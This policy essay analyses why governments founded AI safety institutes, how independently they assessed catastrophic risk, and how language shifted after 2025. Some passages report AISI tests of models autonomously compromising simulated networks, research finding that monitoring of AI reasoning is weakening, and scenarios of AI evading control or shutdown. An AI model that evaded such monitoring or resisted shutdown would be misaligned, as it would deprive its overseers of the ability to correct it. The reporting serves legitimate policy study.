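Of the nine institutes whose origins are clear, only those in Britain, the United States and Japan were new organisations. The other six reused existing bodies, which doesn't mean their governments were insincere. Singapore's centre, for example, already had relevant expertise, and by September 2024 it had tested a frontier model for weaknesses.

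The EU is a more doubtful case, and CFG concludes that its AI Office is not really a safety institute. The Commission designed the office to enforce the AI Act and, according to CFG, gave it a safety institute's duties only when governments announced an international network. More than 100 days after its launch, the office still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit, while the British taskforce had published a progress report after 81 days.

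### What the first institutes shared

Araujo and colleagues concentrate on the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan, which they call the first wave. All three are technical bodies inside government that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. They mainly evaluate models, which means giving a model tasks to find out, for example, whether it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Their work on research, standards and international cooperation mostly supports these evaluations or builds on them.

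In practice the three institutes did quite different things. By October 2024, only the British institute had published significant work on actual tests. The American institute had detailed plans and had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing. The Japanese institute had said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use other institutes' tests.

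Araujo and colleagues deliberately leave aside why the institutes appeared, but they point out that the institutes were doing general evaluations that had little to do with their own countries, so each additional one would probably add less. They suggest that newcomers specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, host parts of the chip supply chain and could study how to govern computing power. A government that only wanted to know how dangerous the models were could have helped fund more testing in London. Founding its own institute makes more sense if it also wanted experts who answered to it, or a seat in the talks.

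Araujo and colleagues also worry about how close the institutes are to industry. An institute needs to see models before their release, and officials who depend on a company's cooperation may hesitate to hold it to account. Voluntary testing could also make governments less willing to adopt binding rules. Araujo and colleagues recommend transparency and would leave regulation to other agencies, though they concede that an agency with both the expertise and the power might write better rules. Three years after Bletchley, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute still has no legal power to make companies share their models.

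### Pressure, imitation and shared staff

Coercive pressure, imitation and shared professional training, DiMaggio and Powell's three sources of isomorphism, all had some part in the spread of institutes.

The clearest pressure to found an institute came from the international network. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their institutes. The US Commerce Department then said that the first meeting would gather experts from each member's "AI safety institute, or equivalent government-backed scientific office" (quoted in Araujo and colleagues). A government that wanted to attend needed a body to send. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, used this argument for an Indian institute, which they said would ensure India's "continued involvement in these conversations". Both were think-tank analysts, so their argument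 does not prove the Indian government's motives. India opened public consultations on an institute that autumn (Iyer 2024, *From Safety to Innovation*).

The pressure was mild, though. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the network's members in December 2025 as Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The list does not include India, which has an institute, or Germany and Italy, which both signed the statement in Seoul. The wish to join can explain why a government wanted something it could call an institute, but not why Britain spends £50 million a year on one.

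Governments' dependence on the companies may also have influenced how they designed the institutes. CFG suggests that the EU AI Office may find it harder to win developers' trust because it also enforces the law against them. So a government that wanted early access to models had a reason not to give its institute regulatory powers. But British ministers preferred light regulation before they needed any company's cooperation, so they might have chosen the same design anyway.

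Imitation was common. Three months after Britain and the United States announced their institutes, Japan founded one with the same name. Mohanty and Bharadwaj call the spread the "Bletchley effect", and Kahn (2026), in *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*, notes that people often hold up the British agency as a model of innovation. But governments copied selectively. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control, according to Singer and colleagues. They adopted the institution without one of the main fears behind the original, so the number of institutes is a poor guide to how many governments share that fear.

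The evidence for shared staff is strong for Britain and the United States. Companies and a few nonprofits had begun serious safety testing only in late 2022 and early 2023, so the institutes had to recruit from a very small profession. Paul Christiano, who had been on the British taskforce, became head of AI safety at the American institute within 74 days of its founding. Jade Leung came to the British taskforce from OpenAI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Shared staff probably explain much less about the other institutes, especially those that run few tests of their own.

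Rivalry between countries also mattered. CFG attributes some of the institutes' growth to each country's desire to shape international rules to fit its own vision. NIST (2026) wrote that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Middle-sized powers are attracted by access to the larger ones. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems.

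### Did governments learn from one another?

Few governments had time to see how the first institutes performed and copy what worked before founding their own. The Americans announced their institute in the same month as the British, and Japan followed three months later. When CFG surveyed the field in September 2024, many institutes were still setting up, and the only public evaluations came from Britain. Governments founding institutes in 2024 therefore had one young body with a good reputation to learn from, whereas cities that adopted smoking bans could study years of results from other cities.

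Governments may still have learned from other experience. CFG reports that the British institute's flexible, start-up style drew on lessons from the COVID pandemic. Japan's decision to rely on other institutes' tests made sense given its shortage of specialists, whether or not its officials had studied how the British institute worked. Canada, France, India and China all chose networks of existing bodies, perhaps because each learned from the one before, or perhaps because a network is the cheapest way to set up an institute.

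Germany had much more time, formally deciding to found an institute on 8 June 2026, more than two and a half years after Britain. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), by five legal researchers, describes the institute's scope as unsettled and argues for organising it as a limited company, for reasons of pay and flexibility. Britain's success in hiring technical staff is an obvious precedent, but it would count as learning by the German government only if officials acted on it. Deciding to have an institute before deciding what it should do looks like emulation, although governments often settle such details late.

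The best evidence of learning comes from after the institutes opened. In 2026 the network completed its first joint guidance on evaluation, which builds on earlier American guidance and covers how to choose tests, compare results and find out what a model can do. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), three members also published papers on problems they had met. Singapore's paper is about testing a complete product instead of the model inside it, Canada's is about how much evaluators can disclose without helping attackers, and France's advises evaluators with few resources to start by asking which results would change a decision. These papers are about how to test models, so they do not show that evidence of danger had persuaded the governments to found institutes.

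### The precedent of UNESCO's science councils

Many governments have adopted the same kind of institution before without an obvious need for it. Finnemore (1993), in *International organizations as teachers of norms*, studied the spread of state bodies for science policy after the Second World War. Finnemore found that states with more scientists, research spending or security threats were not more likely to create these bodies, as we would expect if governments had created them to meet a need. The Republic of the Congo founded a national council for scientific research in 1963, when it reported having nine scientists in research and development.

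The impetus for national bodies to coordinate science came from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its staff taught governments that a modern state ought to have such a body, held regional conferences, and ran missions to set them up in 15 countries. For Lebanon, a UNESCO official drafted a law in the early 1960s, a Lebanese commission wrote its own version, and the two were combined. Even when a government drafted the law alone, the text almost always cited a UNESCO conference.

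Britain has played a similar part for AI. It hosted the first summit and helped organise the second, where more than twenty countries affirmed the role of safety institutes. It now coordinates the network. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that similar organisations have appeared in ten other countries, "often with UK assistance".

The parallel is weakest on need. The Congo had little need for a national council to coordinate nine scientists, but a country with no frontier AI company may still need to understand frontier models, because its citizens use foreign ones and criminals could use them against its hospitals or power stations. The early adopters were also very different from the Congo. Araujo and colleagues observed in 2024 that only high-income countries had founded institutes, and many of those had AI researchers to hire. With so few cases and no agreed measure of need, nobody could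 repeat Finnemore's statistical test on the AI institutes.

Finnemore also warned that working in UNESCO's archives might lead her to overstate UNESCO's influence. Similarly, much of the testimony that other countries followed Britain comes from British ministers and commentators, so it may overstate Britain's influence.

### Why did China found one?

China is the hardest case for any theory that states copied one another. It does not depend on British aid or American models, its government usually prefers to discuss AI at the United Nations, and it has little reason to please the states that created the first institutes. Yet at the Paris summit in February 2025, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and described it as China's version of an AI safety institute.

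Singer and colleagues reconstructed the origins of China's AI safety association from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Some Chinese scientists had been worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, well before the Bletchley summit. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes, a few of these scientists and some well-connected policy experts began to want a Chinese counterpart. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the national institute. The association brought several of the leading institutions together, so the government did not have to choose between them.

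The founders seem to have meant what they said about the danger. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don’t do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A document presented at the Paris launch proposed early-warning thresholds for "catastrophic or existential risks to humans" from AI. France and India had just left loss of control over AI out of their own announcements, so the Chinese experts were not merely repeating the prevailing view that winter.

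The government's motives were probably different. Singer and colleagues think it backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. When they wrote, the association's website existed only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. They could find no separate staff or budget for the association, and its exact relationship with the state was unclear.

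The association is therefore good evidence that some senior Chinese experts are worried, but much weaker evidence that the leadership is. The leadership may be growing more concerned. In April 2025 the official account of a Politburo study session on AI included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a proposal for systems to monitor them. Singer and colleagues suggest that the association's experts may be influencing China's leaders. If so, the leaders' concern came partly from experts who had been signing statements and writing papers with Western scientists since 2023. One of them, Zeng Yi, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and advised on the international scientific report that Bengio chaired.

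### Which institutes do the work?

Decoupling is easiest to detect when an organisation does not do what it claims to do. The British and American institutes are not decoupled by that standard, since both test frontier models. Singapore has done at least some testing, and the EU AI Office has legal powers that no other institute has, though it was slow to hire people who could use them. Canada and France have published on how to evaluate models, which takes expertise but is not the same as evaluating them.

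The Chinese association is at the other end. It mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. Three of its member organisations do, sometimes for catastrophic risks such as help with dangerous chemicals, so it would be unfair to call the association a façade. Singer and colleagues caution, however, that the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear. Japan's institute isn't a clear case of decoupling either, because it said openly that it would leave research and development to others.

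These judgments rest partly on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when most of the institutes were new. An institute that had done nothing after six months may have existed in name only, or it may still have been hiring staff.

A government can also copy an institution for poor reasons and still become better able to form its own view. Once a state employs people who can test a model, they can tell ministers when a company is exaggerating the model's dangers or its safety. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese association could eventually help the government build its own ways to monitor AI companies. Some of the association's member institutions have already adapted a foreign idea for domestic use. After companies promised at Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks, an industry alliance guided by a Chinese ministry produced its own commitments, which 17 Chinese companies signed.

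For this to happen, the institute needs skilled staff, access to the models and the freedom to report an unwelcome result. Several bodies in the table may lack at least one of these. A company can also withdraw access, as Anthropic did in September 2026 when it declined to submit its latest model to the British.

The British institute has released its testing software for anyone to use, and the network's joint guidance will make results from different countries easier to compare. But cooperation between institutes has another drawback, because those that use the same tools and methods can miss the same danger or raise the same false alarm.

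## Which states have examined the risk for themselves?

Britain has most clearly examined catastrophic AI risk for itself, but its strongest evidence comes from tests in 2026, more than two years after it drafted the Bletchley warning. Chinese officials have published a detailed list of risks but much less of the evidence behind it. Most of the other governments that endorsed the warnings share a report by one group of scientists.

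Four questions help distinguish an independent assessment from a restatement of other people's views. Did the body that made the assessment gather its own evidence, such as test results or intelligence, or only read what others had published? Did it have staff who could judge that evidence? Was it free to disagree with ministers, companies and other governments? Did it publish its reasons so that outsiders can check them?

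A body that passes these four tests is independent, but it can still be wrong. Freedom to disagree is the hardest to judge, because people rarely say they felt unable to object. The best sign of it is a finding that somebody powerful would have preferred to leave out.

### The British papers of October 2023

On 25 October 2023, a week before the summit, the British government published three papers on the risks of frontier AI. Sunak had announced the summit in June, so he cannot have relied on the finished papers. But he may have heard early results, because the Government Office for Science wrote one of the papers and had begun its research in April.

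The main paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, says that the government "believes more research into AI risk is needed" and sets out to explain why. It concentrates on evidence for risks and concludes that more research is necessary. This is a reasonable way to brief a summit, but it left little room to find that the danger was small.

They still reported a good deal of doubt. They pointed out that studies on biological and chemical weapons had not yet checked whether a model helped more than a web search would. They said that loss of control would require an AI system to have both a disposition to reduce human control, which it might get from a malicious user or from goals its developers never intended, and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. They thought the systems of the day lacked that ability, and called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly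 disputed risk".

Much of this dispute disappeared during the diplomacy. The discussion paper's passage about AI systems that seek influence is almost identical to the leaked draft's, so the two probably shared an author or a source. But in the paper, the officials attributed the fear to "some experts" and added that others contested it. The final declaration does not mention that experts disagreed.

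Eight outside experts reviewed the main paper. They included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who were already helping the British taskforce, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for arguing that people exaggerate what AI can do.

The Government Office for Science consulted more widely for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). It thanked more than 50 experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis and several of his colleagues at Google DeepMind, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also heard from academics who study the ethics and politics of technology, such as Shannon Vallor and Jack Stilgoe. Their estimates of when AI might match people at most intellectual tasks ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never.

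The officials warned readers that many of the people who expected such systems soon had a commercial interest in them, while independent experts generally could not see how the models worked. The officials thought that companies' need for investment and users was "highly likely to influence the public and private statements from industry figures". Scientists in Sunak's own government were therefore advising people to discount some of what executives said, five months after he met the three chief executives at Downing Street.

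Officials found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could threaten human existence, and reported that many experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace the measures meant to restrain it, gain control over something like weapons or finance, and avoid being switched off. The finding is weak evidence of how large the risk is, because officials would probably have written the same thing about a technology they could not yet measure, whether the true risk was large or tiny.

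The paper also describes five possible futures for 2030, ranging from one in which people use autonomous systems for attacks to one called "AI disappoints". The authors left out largely benign futures on purpose, to help ministers test policies against difficult ones, so the five would be too pessimistic as a forecast.

The third paper, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, comes closest to evidence that only a state could have, because it drew partly on intelligence assessments. It also used British intelligence analysts' probability scale, where "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 percent chance and "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent. The paper predicted that by 2025 generative AI would amplify existing risks more than it created new ones, and rated it unlikely to fully automate hacking by then. It rated it highly likely that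 governments would lack full insight into what companies were doing.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view on the same scale. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years, and that the threat to 2025 would come from improvements to existing methods. Forecasts like these can be proved wrong, which makes them more useful than a statement that something is possible. The hacking forecast seems to have held up, since British testers later reported that no model could complete their expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. But the assessment covered only about two years, which was too short a period to show much about the risk of catastrophe.

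In these papers, British officials weighed the arguments and gave their reasons, including some for doubting the government's own emphasis. But they relied mostly on published research and conversations with experts, and their secret evidence concerned familiar threats such as crime and terrorism.

### A more sceptical committee

Parliamentary committees do not answer to ministers, so they can contradict them. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) contradicted ministers three months after the summit. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written evidence.

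A House of Lords committee defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of 1,000 deaths in Britain or £10 billion of damage. It concluded that this was not likely within three years but could not be ruled out. The committee thought concerns about human extinction were "exaggerated". It considered it almost certain that no such threat would materialise within three years and highly likely that none would within ten. It also thought the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

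Yet the peers wanted to be stricter with AI companies than ministers did. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed to them that an AI catastrophe, unlike a pandemic, had no agreed warning signs. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms.

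The committee also found it hard to judge the size of the various risks because the government had no publicly agreed way of assessing them. The peers cited the 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, Britain's public catalogue of emergencies to plan for, when they outlined worst cases for cyberattacks and terrorism. But they asked the government to publish a separate register of AI risks, which suggests that they did not think the existing one was enough.

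The committee was free to disagree with the government, but much of its evidence came from the same sources. Its specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, had contributed to the government's papers, as had two of its witnesses, Phil Blunsom of the AI company Cohere and John McDermid of the University of York. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all sent submissions, and the peers cited the government's papers repeatedly. The two bodies therefore read much of the same material within a few months of each other but emphasised different things. Apart from the government's access to intelligence, neither had data that the other lacked, so the difference came from judgment.

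They were also closer together than the word "exaggerated" implies. The peers described the chance of an existential threat as "remote", which on the intelligence analysts' scale can be as high as 5 percent. If the peers meant that, they were dismissing a risk that many people would find alarming. Their conclusions don't contradict the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories said only that there was "potential for" catastrophe.

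Some of the evidence is also out of date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the committee that AI systems at the time could not make and carry out long-term plans, an ability that seemed necessary for overcoming human resistance. By 2026, models were carrying out long plans in British officials' own tests.

### What the AI Security Institute found

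Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests AI models itself, so it can produce evidence that the earlier British assessments lacked. AISI says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI.

The staff study hacking by building simulated company networks and testing whether a model can take them over. Taking over one of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It also succeeded at 73 percent of the expert-level hacking tasks that no model had completed before April 2025.

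The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

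Twelve successes out of twelve are hard to put down to luck. A model that really succeeded 78 percent of the time would manage 12 in a row only about once in 20 tries:

0.78¹² ≈ 0.05

The model's true success rate on this network is probably above 78 percent, assuming the runs were independent and the institute did not discard any failures as incomplete.

The test shows less clearly how the models would do against a real company, because the institute switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. It also does not show how often criminals could obtain such a model without safeguards or how much damage they would do with it. The result is strong evidence about what the models can do, but weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless took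 it seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, said that progress had been faster than the institute expected. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that people whose job is to worry about AI simply find what they are looking for.

Other work at the institute bears more directly on loss of control. When a company lets an AI system act on its own, it can use a second model to monitor the first one's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. In May 2026 the institute predicted that such oversight would become harder. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had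 anticipated. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. People are less likely to notice misbehavior in a system that is hard to monitor, though such a system will not necessarily misbehave.

The institute still depends on companies for early access, as Anthropic's refusal that September showed, and for versions of their models without safeguards. All three models in the Zero Energy results came from OpenAI, and the staff wrote that they expected to test other companies' models. A company that can choose when to cooperate has some influence over which results the public sees. That influence did not prevent an alarming result in this case, though OpenAI might see some advertising value in having the most capable model.

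The institute does not need permission to test some models, because several developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. AISI compared two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models and found that they were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Any state with enough skilled staff and computing power could test published models itself and so have its own evidence of roughly where the frontier stood half a year earlier.

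AISI is also part of a government department, so ministers could in principle pressure it. Its published findings show no sign that they have, but outsiders would not necessarily know if ministers had.

### China's framework

In September 2024, China's national computer emergency centre and TC260, which writes many of the country's technical standards for AI, released an AI Safety Governance Framework. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. They released version 2.0 a year later, and *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American nonprofit that works on AI risk, cites a version 3.0.

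Sheehan and Singer (2025), in a Carnegie Endowment study titled *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, write that version 2.0 took catastrophic risk more seriously than version 1.0. The drafters warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping such material out of training data. They also put human control first in a new list of principles, and suggested "circuit breakers" that could stop a system in an extreme situation. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the revision had brought existential risks into Chinese policy.

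Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was mainly for domestic use rather than for foreigners. Its drafters did say that they wrote the first version to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and they published official English translations of both versions. But they released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, although they could have waited a few days for the UN General Assembly. Within ten days TC260 was recruiting organisations to draft a standard for grading AI risks, and the first version had already led to binding rules on labelling AI-generated content. If the framework is mainly domestic, it is better evidence of what Chinese officials think than China's signature at Bletchley, where they had diplomatic reasons to agree.

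The framework is weaker as evidence about the danger. It pairs nearly thirty risks with countermeasures, but Sheehan and Singer describe no experiments behind the warnings about weapons or loss of control. They also note that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, and that China's system for testing frontier risks lags behind the American one. The drafters had plenty of expertise, since they acknowledged help from leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. But they worked under a powerful regulator, and it is hard to tell whether they could have published a conclusion the party disliked.

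China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that China understands safe AI in a fundamentally different way from the West, and criticises Western researchers, including Sheehan, for seeing convergence. The Chinese term *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so two officials can both endorse "AI safety" when one means keeping AI under human control and the other means censoring political content. It was written two months before version 2.0, whose passages on weapons and human control are harder to explain as a difference in vocabulary.

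Chinese experts also read Western sources. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) was written for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, by a group from Chinese institutions. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the study. To show that AI risks were growing, it cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, which counted 11,079 attacks in a year, and OECD data showing that recorded AI incidents rose nearly twentyfold between 2019 and 2024. It also draws on two American think tanks, RAND and Brookings, to criticise American export controls. Because the project was international, it may overstate how much Chinese officials depend on foreign research.

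The newsletter AI Safety in China lists papers in which Chinese researchers measured the risk that AI agents would copy themselves, and tested ways to make protein-design models safe and to stop people retraining models for harmful purposes. It also reports that an expert at a leading Chinese security think tank warned that AI could cause great powers to misjudge each other, a danger the Bletchley signatories did not mention. Western researchers had already tested GPT-4 for self-replication in 2023, but a Chinese laboratory that runs its own experiment can still get a different answer. China's experts therefore seem partly independent of Western ones. They share many of the ideas and some of the sources, but have started to produce their own results.

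### One report for 29 countries

The governments at Bletchley asked for a scientific report that all of them could use. The second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February. More than 30 people write the report, with Bengio as chair. Outside specialists review early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to a group of senior academics, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel that governments and international organisations nominate. The writers decide which comments to accept.

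Under this arrangement no minister can veto a sentence, so a country's place on the panel does not show that its government, or even its nominee, agrees with any particular finding. The writers state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or of any individual who worked on it. Where the evidence is unsettled, they try to set out the alternatives, for example that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Two sceptics also took part, Narayanan as a senior adviser and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor as a member of the writing group.

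The panel's published list consists of 29 of the 30 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley or the Seoul text. The United States is the only one missing. So almost every government that signed those warnings now has access to the same scientific advice.

Many of the advisers had also helped Britain in 2023. Bengio, Narayanan and McDermid had reviewed its main discussion paper, and Hinton, Nick Jennings and Helen Margetts, all senior advisers in 2026, had contributed to the paper from the Government Office for Science. Nine of the fourteen people in the international report's secretariat work for AISI, though a secretariat does not decide what scientists write. A government that checked the British papers against the international report would partly be consulting the same people twice, though they may have been the best choices each time.

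The writers summarise existing research and do not run their own tests, so some of their evidence comes from companies. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The writers also rely on AI companies' security analyses for evidence that state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. The companies chose what to publish, though these may be the best sources available.

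The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, covers the opportunities and effects of AI as well as its risks. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and it too is meant to summarise existing research each year without prescribing policy. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their own report in 2026 to the emerging risks of the most capable systems, partly so that the two would complement each other. But Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two bodies will be less independent of each other than their different mandates suggest, although he writes neither report alone.

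Sharing a panel makes sense for most countries. Rwanda and Chile could not easily hire a hundred AI experts each, and those experts would read many of the same studies anyway. But governments that rely on the panel's report will all repeat any mistake in it, for example about how much a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

Governments can still use the same report for different purposes and choose which of its facts to act on. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power. His British counterpart, Kanishka Narayan, wrote about security, trust and growth.

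### How many governments have done their own work?

| Assessment | Own evidence | Own staff | Freedom to disagree | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British government papers, 2023 | Some intelligence, but mostly interviews and published research | Yes, with outside reviewers | Considerable, though the main paper was meant to justify more research | Yes, except for the intelligence |
| House of Lords committee, 2024 | Hearings and submissions, no tests | A small team and a specialist adviser | Yes, and it criticised ministers | Yes |
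| AI Security Institute, 2026 | Yes, from its own tests | Yes | Probably, but it belongs to a ministry and needs companies' cooperation | Yes |
| China's framework, version 2.0, 2025 | Little visible | Yes, with help from universities and companies | Unclear | Partly, as a list of risks and countermeasures |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No tests of its own | Independent writers, not one state's officials | Yes, for the writers | Yes |
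| UN scientific panel | Summarises existing research | Independent members, not one state's officials | Members serve in a personal capacity | Meant to report every year |

Britain's institute comes closest to passing all four tests. Of the 30 countries that endorsed the Bletchley or Seoul text, five others have done some relevant work. China has its framework, the United States and Singapore have tested frontier models, and Canada and France have published advice on how to test them. That leaves at most 24 countries with no work of their own, or 26 if advice on testing does not count as examining the danger. The real number could be much lower, because ministries and parliaments publish in dozens of languages and intelligence agencies often do not publish.

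The published assessments may also make governments look more worried than they are. A government that thinks the danger negligible has little reason to pay for a long report, so its view is more likely to go unrecorded. The Lords committee is the only body in the table that called fears of extinction exaggerated, and it examined them because its own government had given them so much attention.

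## What happened to the language when governments changed?

If a government warned of catastrophe because of the evidence, it should keep warning while the evidence holds, whoever wins the next election. In 2025 the American government stopped issuing such warnings and the British government changed how it phrased them. Over the same period, AISI reported rapid growth in models' abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry.

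The comparison is only a rough test. AISI also found that companies' safeguards were improving, so the danger did not necessarily grow as fast as the capabilities. A newly elected government may set new priorities without disputing any facts. But a government that had changed its mind about the danger should be able to say what it had learned.

### The American reversal

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend,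 revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

The new order does not discuss the dangers, let alone find that they were smaller than Biden's officials had thought. Trump's advisers may have formed a view before the election, but the new government had no time to make its own assessment in its first three days.

Vice-President JD Vance explained the administration's thinking at the Paris summit on 11 February, saying he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of ...". He said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He mainly argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that holding back would put America's future at risk. He also warned that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, politicians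 should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. His warning is a good reason to discount what companies say about the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

Vance told other governments to worry about something else first, but he never said that the risk of catastrophe was small. Near the end of his speech he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, which was dangerous in the wrong hands, and added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He also promised to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people".

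### Two refusals in Paris and two signatures in New Delhi

The Paris statement had moved away from catastrophic risk before the Americans and British refused to sign it. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, but the only risks they promise to keep addressing are those "to information integrity". Much of the rest is about access to AI, jobs and energy use. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, called the declaration a "welcome shift" from the earlier summits.

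Of the 28 countries that had warned at Bletchley of catastrophic harm, 22 signed this milder text. The exceptions were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the 22 still had the same party or leader in power, so elections cannot explain why their language changed. France hosted in 2025 and wanted to talk about other things.

The United States declined to give its reasons for refusing to sign the declaration, according to the Law Gazette. A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), answered a question from the House of Lords in almost the same words. If Britain really refused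 because the text was too weak on security, its refusal was more in keeping with the Bletchley warning than signing would have been.

Others doubted the explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC reported that Britain was trying to stay on good terms with him. Downing Street denied following the Americans. It said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025), which could cover almost any objection. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the refusal might be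 a signal to markets and trade partners more than a major shift in policy.

A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It is just as vague about security and contains no warning of severe harm, so Britain's complaint about the Paris text seems to apply to it too. British ministers may have seen other merits in it or wanted to avoid offending India. Neither country had changed its ruling party since Paris, so party politics alone cannot explain why both refused one mild text and then accepted another.

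### New names for the institutes

On 14 February 2025, three days after the refusal in Paris, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department were handling. It would continue to study chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would gain a team working on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

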